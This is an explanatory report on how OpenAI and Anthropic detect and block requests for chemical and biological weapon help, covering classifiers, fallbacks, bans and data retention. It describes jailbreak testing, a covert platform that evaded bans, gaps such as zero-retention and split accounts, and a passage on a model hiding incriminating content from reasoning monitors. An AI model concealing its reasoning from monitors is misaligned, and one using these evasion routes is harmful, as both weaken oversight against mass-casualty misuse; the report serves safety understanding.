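# How AI developers monitor for attempts to obtain chemical and biological weapon information

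## What are AI developers watching for, and why does the job fall to them?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run AI models on their own servers, and people reach those models through a website, an app or another firm's software. The companies scan this traffic for signs that someone wants help with a chemical or biological weapon. They block answers, review and ban accounts, and in extreme cases may alert the police. The industry groups these weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN, but does not give all four equal attention. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, staff measure models' biological and chemical abilities at each major release, while nuclear and radiological abilities are listed for further research.

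The basic defence is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but it sometimes fails. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer what it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field. Developers therefore also use classifiers, which are separate automated systems that label a request or an answer as allowed or blocked, and employ people to investigate the accounts that the classifiers flag.

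### What counts as dangerous help

Developers care about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other sources give. Libraries and search engines already hold many dangerous facts, so a model that repeats one of them changes little.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with its model Claude Opus 4. They target help with "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows" that adds to what people could do without a language model. They do not aim to keep anyone from learning a single, commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, or to stop a jailbreak that works only in isolated cases, though a filter may catch either by accident. This seems sensible, because a formula does little to help anyone build a weapon, and a filter triggered by every mention of sarin would mostly catch students and journalists.

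A patient user could still collect pieces of information that each look harmless. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for a product that browses the web and carries out tasks, lists this among the remaining risks and rates it as low. The test behind that rating provides only weak evidence for it.

For the same product, OpenAI sorted biological content into three groups. The first, "biological weaponization," covers help that has almost no legitimate use, and the company trained the model to refuse all of it. The second, "high risk dual use," covers practical help with designing, altering, growing or deploying an organism that copies itself. The model may discuss these topics in general terms but must not give detailed, usable instructions. The third group is low-risk and covers ordinary scientific explanation, which the model provides.

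Most of the difficulty comes from the middle group, dual-use requests. Dual use means knowledge or work that serves both beneficial and harmful ends, and it is common in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples: makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with such work can read the same whether it comes from a legitimate researcher or someone who intends harm. Anthropic adds that sophisticated bad actors know this and disguise dangerous tasks as normal research.

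Developers also distinguish users by skill. In OpenAI's framework, a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. An expert already has the training and might use a model to work faster or get further. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI planned for novices who acquire or make a known biological threat and use it, and for experts who create or modify one. It expected either kind of user to need weeks or months of persistent questioning. The framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

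The concern has since extended to governments. Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards with sophisticated non-state attackers in mind. By August 2026 it was also citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which a frontier model could speed up.

### Biology first, chemistry alongside

Most of the detail that the two companies have published concerns biology. OpenAI explains why in a footnote to its framework. It promises safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it considers biological ones potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as the indicator for the whole category. A model that scores high enough on these tests therefore triggers the chemical safeguards too, without a separate chemistry test. The biological tests could miss a model that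 became dangerous in chemistry first.

OpenAI declared ChatGPT agent highly capable in the "Biological and Chemical" domain, but little of what it has made public about the product's safeguards concerns chemistry. The tests it reported under that heading are biological, the first stage of its filter checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and the high-risk dual-use group covers only agents that replicate themselves, which excludes all chemicals. Anthropic's published coverage is wider. It trained its 2025 classifiers on CBRN requests as a whole, and in August 2026 the dual-use subjects it kept away from its strongest public model included toxicology and molecular design as well as virology.

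### When the stronger safeguards switch on

Filters use computing power and block some honest users, so developers reserve the strictest ones for models that reach a capability threshold. This is the level of ability at which the developer's own policy, generally called a safety framework, calls for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for biology and chemistry:

- **High.** The model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse in place before release, along with tighter security.
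- **Critical.** The model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering work itself when someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

If OpenAI compared each model with last year's tools, which include last year's models, instead of using the fixed date in the first definition, every release could look like a small improvement and none would reach the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

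These thresholds date from April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on the company's legal duties published in May 2026, still described the older policy as the foundation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the policy, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Cybersecurity prompted the change. An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and another model, Astra, looked close to the Critical threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and declared Astra the company's first Critical model, again for cybersecurity and not for biology.

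Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and has published versions of it since September 2023. In the version that governed Claude Opus 4, a model that reached a capability threshold required a higher AI Safety Level, or ASL. Under ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous CBRN requests. ASL-3 added real-time classifiers, wider monitoring and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had to apply the higher protections unless it had shown that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

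Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy, releasing version 3.0 in February 2026, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). It now publishes risk reports that quantify the danger across all the models it has deployed, and roadmaps with detailed safety goals. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the right to request external review of those reports. Version 3.3, in force from 26 May 2026, revised the single threshold that covers producing both novel chemical and novel biological weapons. The stated purpose was to track "the threat model of concern" more closely.

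In April 2025, OpenAI put a monitor for biological and chemical requests on its reasoning model o3. In May, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4, before it had determined whether the model needed them. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, while acknowledging that it too lacked definitive evidence. Its earlier models had been close to that threshold, each new one had improved a little, and the company judged that these small gains could together lead a model to cross it. In 2025, then, neither label meant that the developer had found its model could help a novice build a weapon.

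Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. When the classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to a less capable model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. In August, a narrower classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing, but professional research in dual-use fields stayed blocked.

### How much do the models help?

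The most careful public evidence on novices comes from a randomised laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without guidance on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help a beginner without those filters.

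Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, so by that measure the models gave no help. The other results favored the model group. In cell culture, the task of keeping living cells growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could have been anywhere from a modest hindrance to a considerable help. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model.

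Too few participants finished the core tasks for the trial to support firm conclusions. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. They later calculated that, with so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate pieces, so the trial did not test whether a novice could complete a whole project alone.

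OpenAI ran a smaller exercise before it released ChatGPT agent. It recruited contractors trained in sciences other than biology and gave each two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources, the other with ChatGPT agent available. Each quiz had 10 to 15 questions that called for long answers about anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. Graders gave partial credit based on how specific and complete the answers were. The average scores, with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows:

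| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI chose its group sizes to detect a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations or more, and found none. The test could easily have missed a smaller benefit, and the six-point rise on abrin is compatible with one. OpenAI also ran the exercise to test its safeguards, on a pre-release version of the product, so a low score may reflect the model's refusals as much as gaps in its knowledge.

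Another problem is that the participants had an hour, while the adversary in OpenAI's own threat model keeps trying for weeks or months. OpenAI nonetheless cited the quiz as its reason for thinking that users could not piece together dangerous knowledge bit by bit.

People with more training may get more out of a model. OpenAI asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that had no refusal training. They saw the largest gains for graduate students and for researchers moving in from other fields, who have the laboratory experience to judge an answer. Beginners would still lack practical skill, and the model still got details wrong in ways that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that their own result was weak because novices may not recognise a bad answer or know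 what to ask next. If that is right, the same models help experts, the other group in OpenAI's threat model, more than trials with novices indicate.

Anthropic's conclusion about Fable 5 is much less reassuring than either set of results. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It also wrote that its assessments show the model "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning abilities the actor could not find elsewhere. The company had made no such statement about Claude Opus 4.

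This does not contradict the earlier studies, which tested earlier models. The newest model in the laboratory trial came out in August 2025, about ten months before Fable 5. Users have had time to get better at prompting, and developers have built biology tools on general models, and these tools make fewer of the errors that held the novices back. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. Their trial also gives some reason for caution about assuming a large uplift, since the models they used had scored very well on written biology tests but made little difference in laboratory work. Anthropic's announcement gives no test scores and does not specify which users would gain the most. Its judgement may well be correct, but the size of the uplift is still uncertain.

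### Why the developer does the watching

Nobody initially assigned this work to AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the first versions of their frameworks in 2023, before California and the European Union introduced legal duties. But only the developers were in a position to do the work. On a hosted service, every question and answer passes through the developer's servers, and no one else can read the exchange except the user and sometimes a business that has built its own product on the model. Laboratory suppliers see orders and police see what people report to them, but neither sees chatbot conversations. Developers lose this access with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run at home.

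The developer can also step in before an answer arrives. OpenAI scans all traffic on ChatGPT agent, checking the user's message, the model's calls to outside tools, and the final output in each turn of a conversation. The developer can also see what an account has been asking about over a longer period, which matters if a serious attempt takes months. A single question about growing bacteria could come from any biology student, and a reviewer would need to see the surrounding questions to think otherwise.

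## How does a system decide whether to block an answer?

A student might ask a chatbot how a vaccine prepares the immune system for an infection, while another user asks for help with a repeatedly failing laboratory experiment on a respiratory virus. The student's question is textbook material, but the other request involves a type of work that OpenAI restricts, even though many of the people who do it are scientists looking for cures.

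Both requests go through the same layers of protection. The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate software checks what the user typed and what the model wrote. The user then gets an answer, a refusal or a block. On Anthropic's Fable 5, the user may instead get an answer from a less capable model.

### What the model does unaided

Developers train models to refuse largely by showing them examples. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on real user traffic, invented conversations and mixtures of the two, built around scenarios in which someone pursues a dangerous agent. It also trained the model against jailbreaks, including some written by other AI models tasked with breaking it.

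The system often limits its answer instead of refusing. OpenAI uses the term "safe completions" for responses that stay within its policy, including general answers that leave out usable detail. The student gets a full explanation of vaccines, while the user with the failing experiment should get a general account of the science without instructions for fixing the procedure. Only weaponization calls for an outright refusal. OpenAI gives the example of a request for help hiding an order from DNA suppliers' screening.

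At this layer, the model's decision is based on the conversation, including any reason the user gives for asking. The model cannot verify that reason, such as a claim to work at a vaccine institute. It may also lack access to the user's earlier conversations. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory switched off to prevent data theft, so the model had no record of previous conversations.

Training also makes the model strongly inclined to refuse, but the right prompt can overcome this. In one test, OpenAI used attack prompts that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra withstood 97.3% of the attacks seeking high-risk biology information, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap exaggerates the difference in ordinary use because the attacks were designed for older models. The test also excluded the classifiers that protect both models in normal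 use. However, half the prompts came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorized the attacks.

The improvement did not fully carry over to the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. OpenAI found that the model resisted jailbreaks less well and adjusted its refusal boundary for high-risk requests. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited the company with reporting the decline plainly and described the problem as partly mitigated.

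This is the main argument for putting separate checks around the model. The checks help most if they fail on different inputs than the model does. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers, to "decorrelate" the safeguards. If they were all trained on the same examples, one disguised request might get past all of them.

### A quick check for topic, a slower one for danger

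ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, came with two automated checks in addition to its training. The first is a fast classifier that determines only whether the text concerns biology. If it does, the system passes the text to the second, a reasoning model that classifies the response under OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. This presumably saves a good deal of computing power, since most conversations don't concern biology and never need the slower model.

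The topic classifier detects whether a conversation is about biology, not whether it is dangerous. The vaccine question and the virus experiment both trigger it, while a request for help with a tax return should not. OpenAI tuned it to catch at least 95% of biological content, so a few conversations about biology never reach the monitor. In those conversations, the system relies on the model's own training to refuse harmful requests.

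The monitor sorts responses more finely, into the three groups described earlier: weaponization, high-risk dual use and low-risk dual use. The two dual-use groups differ in how practical the help is. A response is low-risk if it would not directly equip someone to run a laboratory experiment, do comparable research on a computer or obtain materials. Meaningful practical help with a self-replicating organism is high-risk, even where the purpose may be a vaccine or a medicine.

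An explanation of how vaccines work is therefore low-risk, and the student sees it. The response about the virus experiment is also low-risk if the model kept to general principles, so the user can read it. If the model diagnosed the fault when it shouldn't have, the response is high-risk and the monitor should block it. OpenAI describes the monitor as sorting generated responses, so a user who asks an alarming question can still see the answer if it is low-risk. That seems sensible, since a user gains nothing from an alarming question if the model answers it with school biology.

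The taxonomy's boundaries are a matter of judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that experts do not fully agree on how to treat dual-use technologies, so some high-risk content may get through. It considers it more likely that the system will block content that isn't high-risk, because it drew its policy conservatively.

A plain chatbot would need checks only on the user's message and the final output. OpenAI also scans ChatGPT agent's calls to outside tools, because a vague request might lead the agent to look up something specific.

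While ChatGPT agent works, it shows the user a running account of its steps and a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI warned that forbidden material could appear there briefly, even if the system then blocks the final answer, but thought such fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

FAR.AI, which OpenAI brought in to attack the product before launch, found that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools. An attacker who defeated that monitoring might therefore defeat the whole defence. FAR.AI still preferred this approach to checking only the final answer, because the reasoning helps show how the model has interpreted a request.

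Newer models may weaken that advantage. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. The tests covered models that sabotage a task or underperform on purpose, so the findings may not apply when a user asks for help with a weapon. They still give developers a reason to be more cautious about relying on a monitor that depends on candid reasoning.

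### What OpenAI has changed since

Fourteen months later, OpenAI kept the two checks for GPT-6 Astra, and it runs them on all conversations with the model. The topic check now uses several classifiers and covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. If any classifier flags the text, the text goes to the monitor. OpenAI calls the monitor a "safety reasoner" and compares it to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it had released for sorting content according to a written policy.

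The restrictions cover more chemistry than they did in 2025. OpenAI's examples for Astra include improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin and scaling up a restricted process, as well as troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment.

These examples also show that the monitor and the model no longer apply the same limits. OpenAI uses the monitor to restrict some dual-use help that Astra's training would allow. If an ordinary user asked about the virus experiment, Astra might write a useful answer, but the monitor would block it. Putting the stricter limits in the monitor lets OpenAI relax them for particular customers without training a different model. It does this for life-science organisations it has vetted, while still blocking the most dangerous categories.

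OpenAI has also added a check that runs while the model is still writing. An activation classifier examines the model's activations, the internal numerical values it computes at each step of producing text, for patterns that tend to come before harmful content. When it finds one, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and runs a separate check on the content. If that check confirms that the content is harmful, the system ends the answer there; otherwise the text resumes.

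A classifier that uses a model's activations can intervene before the model generates the dangerous part of an answer. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune a new classifier for each model. The company introduced the technique with GPT-5.6 Sol and another model, Terra, and reserves it for higher-risk uses.

The protection around a request therefore depends on which model receives it. When OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later in September 2026, it gave them the GPT-5.6 generation's safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was rated High for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI called the model's protections its "strongest safeguards yet," and that its safety report again describes real-time safeguards as a layer separate from the model's training.

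### How Anthropic turns written rules into a filter

Anthropic builds its filters with a method called constitutional classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in the January 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that describes which content to restrict and which to allow. A language model uses the rules to write many example questions and answers of both kinds, including examples in other languages and in disguised forms. Anthropic then trains a classifier on those examples to label new text.

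The harmless examples are as important as the harmful ones. Without them, a classifier could do well in training by flagging anything about biology, and it would then block the student's vaccine question too. When Anthropic announced the method, it gave the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output. The output classifier judged the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop the answer partway through. Together, the classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, a large increase for a service with millions of users. Another drawback was that the output classifier judged the answer without seeing the question, which can change what the answer means. For example, a list of quantities could be part of a cake recipe or part of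 the instructions for making a chemical weapon.

A follow-up paper from January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham and colleagues, addressed both problems. Its classifiers judge each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To reduce computation, a light classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. The system also uses probes, small classifiers that work from the model's activations. These add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The full system used about a fortieth of the computing power of a single heavy classifier that judged every exchange in full.

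Anthropic and OpenAI use rather similar designs. Both run a low-compute check on everything, run a more compute-intensive check on whatever the first one flags, and make some use of the model's internal state. They differ in what the first check detects. OpenAI's detects a topic, so every biology question goes to the second check, including the student's. Anthropic's detects signs of harm, which should send fewer innocent questions to the second check but relies more on the weaker first check.

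Anthropic can revise a filter while a model is in use, as it did with the biology filter on Claude Fable 5. The original filter was so broad that the vaccine question would very likely have triggered it. Over several weeks in summer 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and outside experts for comments. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that the classifier still caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

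The version released in August lets through ordinary questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. The student should now get an answer from Fable 5 itself. The virus experiment still sets off the filter, because Anthropic restricts virology as a dual-use field. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin by having the classifier block requests that are very likely harmless but close to the restricted area.

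### A weaker answer in place of none

The fallback on Fable 5 goes to Claude Opus 5, a capable model with less biological ability, and users can see when it happens.

A fallback withholds less than a refusal does, because a weaker model can still answer the question. The user with the failing virus experiment gets whatever Opus 5, the weaker model, will provide, which may be a refusal. A student whose question sets off the filter by mistake will probably still get a good explanation, because explaining how vaccines work doesn't require the most powerful model.

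This makes errors less harmful, which helps explain how Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with such a crude filter. The company knew the filter would annoy people doing legitimate biology work. The alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, even for people who wanted the model for unrelated work.

This tradeoff is worse for professional biologists because they are the most likely to need the stronger model and to ask questions that trigger a fallback. Anthropic says it is working on separate access for them.

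The fallback works as a defence only if Opus 5 is much less useful to an attacker than the main model. Anthropic says that it is, and gives this as the reason for sending requests to it. But what counts as a weak model changes quickly, and a company that switches to a stronger fallback model would need to check again that it is still far enough behind the main model in biology.

### What a single message cannot show

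Even a better classifier could not distinguish a vaccine developer's request about the virus experiment from an attacker's identical one, because the requests differ only in who sent them and what that person plans to do next. The topic classifier can detect that a message concerns biology, and the monitor can detect that an answer contains practical help, but neither result shows whether the same person asked about the previous step a month ago.

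The rest of the conversation sometimes shows whether an answer should be blocked. OpenAI tests Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, in which harmful intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. It also runs those tests with a safeguard called "safety context," which combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI reported gains for Astra on all of these tests, but the tests did not cover biological or chemical weapons. A weapons project would probably be harder to recognise because, according to OpenAI, it would stretch over weeks or months, and a user can start a new conversation at any time.

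OpenAI accepts part of this limitation. It writes that it is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer, because it supposes that an attacker would need repeated help, tailored to each problem as it came up. Refusals, blocks and bans are meant to create "meaningful friction", and each new attempt gives the system another chance to detect the attacker.

The reasoning is plausible for novices. Few of the beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues finished the core tasks even with unfiltered models, so an occasional leaked answer seems unlikely to be enough for a novice to succeed. The reasoning is less convincing for a trained virologist, who may have only one problem left to solve. OpenAI makes the argument specifically for its High threshold, which concerns novices. It calls the need for repeated help a hypothesis and is preparing different safeguards for models that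 could help experts create new threats.

One way to take a user's history into account is to change how the model treats that user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for users its systems have flagged as potentially high-risk. The model then treats a wider range of dual-use questions with caution, so a borderline laboratory question that would normally get a detailed answer may get only a general one.

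This works only if the developer can tell which messages belong together, which isn't always possible on some of its services. Many people use a model through another company's software, and their requests may all arrive under that company's account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier for each end user, so it can trace a pattern to one person without cutting off everyone else. Some requests also arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI says its monitor for misbehaving AI agents, a separate system, cannot join these requests into a continuous record. Any attempt to detect a slow-moving weapons project in the same traffic would have the same problem.

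## How do developers find and act against the person behind the requests?

When a filter blocks an answer, the user still has the account and can ask again, so the company needs to notice who keeps asking. As part of its case for releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI argued that if the model gave dangerous help and the filters let it through, its staff and automated systems would still detect the misuse and respond before it led to severe harm.

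### From a flag to a decision

The next check after the real-time filter is usually automated too. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "offline" monitors that run separately from the live conversation. Because no one is waiting for the result, these monitors can take longer and use more computing power than the real-time filters, and Anthropic reports that they perform better. They can't stop an answer that the user has already read, but they help Anthropic improve the real-time filters by showing how often those filters miss something or block an innocent question.

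According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a blocked biology answer triggers an automated review, followed by human review when needed. For ChatGPT agent, the human review involved experts in biological threats. An ordinary content moderator would struggle to tell a routine question about growing a virus from a worrying one.

OpenAI's reviewers consider the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time, according to *Our commitment to community safety*, a post mainly about violence. They do this because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer examination or decide that the user broke the rules. For the user with the failing virus experiment, the previous month's messages might show a vaccine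 project with ordinary setbacks, or a series of questions that no vaccine project would need.

A developer can respond in several ways short of a ban. In June 2026, OpenAI told users that if they made many risky-looking biology or cybersecurity requests, it could temporarily run extra checks on every request from their account, whatever the subject. The checks could apply in both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and could last longer if there was new risky activity. By late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned account-wide checks. OpenAI now told users that a notice about a check did not by itself mean they had broken a rule, and invited those who were repeatedly blocked by mistake to contact support.

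OpenAI can also switch on the stricter refusal boundary it trained into Astra, or suspend the account. For a serious violation, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may ban the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. The user can appeal. In extreme cases, the company may notify the police.

OpenAI describes these steps without saying how many requests, or what kind, lead from one to the next. Withholding this is reasonable because attackers could use a published limit to learn how far they can go, but it also leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the company acts too early or too late.

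### When the user belongs to another company

Suppose a firm sells a study app that sends students' questions to an OpenAI model. OpenAI may have no name, email address or payment record for the student who typed a particular question, and if it bans the firm's account, every student loses the app.

OpenAI publishes a procedure for these business customers. It introduced the checks with GPT-5, and its guide still describes them in terms of that model:

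1. OpenAI classifies the requests into risk thresholds.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

The week gives an honest firm time to find the user responsible. If a weapons project takes months, the delay probably adds little risk. The procedure works less well when the firm is dishonest, because the email alerts it that OpenAI has noticed something. OpenAI reserves the right to block an account, so it presumably doesn't have to wait a week in a flagrant case.

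The end-user identifiers mentioned earlier are stable codes, ideally scrambled versions of an email address or internal ID, so OpenAI doesn't learn who the person is. If a user looks suspicious, OpenAI can delay the start of an answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it can block that user's code from its models. The guide lists biology and chemistry as areas where OpenAI may currently do this. It also says that OpenAI currently can't unblock an individual identifier, so even a mistaken block can't be reversed.

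The identifiers are optional, but OpenAI warns that if a firm doesn't use them, OpenAI may not be able to limit enforcement to the person who sent the request. Even with them, OpenAI depends on the firm's cooperation. Only the firm can connect an identifier to a person, and it has to send the same identifier for that person across sessions and OpenAI interfaces. It also has to stop a blocked person from signing up again under another name.

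### OpenAI's test on its own attackers

Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested its enforcement on its red teamers, the people it had asked to attack the product. It sent two days of their traffic through its automated and human review. Every red teamer active on those days was placed in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff reviewed and banned their accounts.

The automated system flagged the right accounts, the flags reached a person, and that person acted. This is useful evidence that the parts of the process work together, since a company could easily have good classifiers but nobody reviewing what they flag.

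But the testers were easy to catch. OpenAI's expert red teamers, for instance, had instructions to score as highly as they could on a list of dangerous content, which would produce many alarming requests close together. Someone working on a project for months might make far fewer in any two days. The test also couldn't measure how often reviewers would wrongly ban legitimate users, because all the traffic came from people playing attackers and banning every account would have produced a perfect result.

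OpenAI did not report how many accounts it banned, how long it took to ban them, whether the reviewers knew they were looking at testers, or whether any banned tester tried to return. A harder test would hide a few testers among real biologists for several weeks, then count how many testers the reviewers caught, how quickly, and how many biologists they banned by mistake.

### What threat intelligence teams add

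A reviewer normally starts with one account. Threat intelligence teams investigate the people and organisations behind several accounts and look for connections such as shared network infrastructure.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues for having such a team. It contends that users who openly state a wish to cause harm are often not very sophisticated, and that more capable actors disguise their requests, which become worrying only in context. In one case, Anthropic's classifier had already blocked every request connected with a grant application. Staff investigated further because of the subject and the institution involved, and found a platform that the classifier alone would have missed, which gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude.

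Anthropic banned all the accounts it associated with that platform, but the operator regained access within days. Bans can still be worthwhile if they interrupt the work and force people to rebuild, but a developer achieves little if it bans an account and then stops looking. The weaknesses OpenAI listed and planned for also include banned users who return and people who spread their activity over several accounts.

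Many people may also share one account. Anthropic found a reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Questions from several harmless projects might together look like one dangerous project, and a single dangerous customer might go unnoticed among the rest. Reading more of the account's history helps only if the investigator can first work out who wrote which part.

A developer may also ban someone without thinking they wanted a weapon. Anthropic banned some of the scientists it investigated because they used Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service, and it says explicitly that it is not claiming they intended harm. Enforcing a location rule is much easier, since evidence of a false location is simpler to get than evidence of intent. Such bans also mean that the number of banned accounts would be a poor measure of how many people are seeking weapons.

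Investigators can also warn other companies, since a banned user can try a competitor. The operator of the covert platform had built a system that sent another company's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. It has also worked with outside vendors who watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

Some AI developers share information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing that it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information. *FMF Information Sharing* lists threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, among the things they share. In a set of slides, Forum staff define threats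 as those aimed at gaining unauthorised access to a model or manipulating it.

The definitions for this exchange clearly cover a new jailbreak, but much less clearly cover the details of a banned virologist who only asked a lot of questions. Anthropic's example shows that companies sometimes warn each other about particular operations, but the published terms don't show that one member would routinely learn whom another had banned.

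### Monitoring without stored conversations

Investigators need records of a user's earlier requests to compare them with new ones. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days when businesses use its models through its programming interface (API). These logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Thirty days is short for investigating an attempt that could last weeks or months, but OpenAI can keep material longer if it reasonably needs to do so to prevent harm.

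Some customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. Real-time filters still work, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. A project made up of harmless-looking questions could leave an investigator with almost nothing to examine.

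Anthropic tried to close this gap in June 2026. When it released Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, it required 30 days of data retention, even for businesses that had previously had none. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only when its systems compare many requests. An Anthropic risk report, quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention."

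Customers objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms found they could not adopt them without breaching privacy requirements, including the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Less than three months after imposing the requirement, Anthropic offered eligible customers a temporary exemption.

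The default retention period remains 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to Fable 5.2, released in November, and limits the exemption to eligible organisations' internal business applications. Certain products built on Claude may pass the exemption on to their own eligible business customers. This carries some risk. In its misuse report, published the same month as the exemption, Anthropic wrote that the covert platform had used a zero-retention service to hide content, and that its users kept reaching Claude through partners with such arrangements even after the bans. The report also lists data retention among the things a developer needs to offer advanced biological abilities safely. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it, but it would have less evidence for detecting the misuse.

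Both companies are now building systems meant to detect patterns across conversations without letting their staff read them. OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. Either the customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it encrypted and the customer holds the key. Automated monitors compare related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of any problem they find. OpenAI can act on this information, and a customer who appeals can choose to reveal the conversation.

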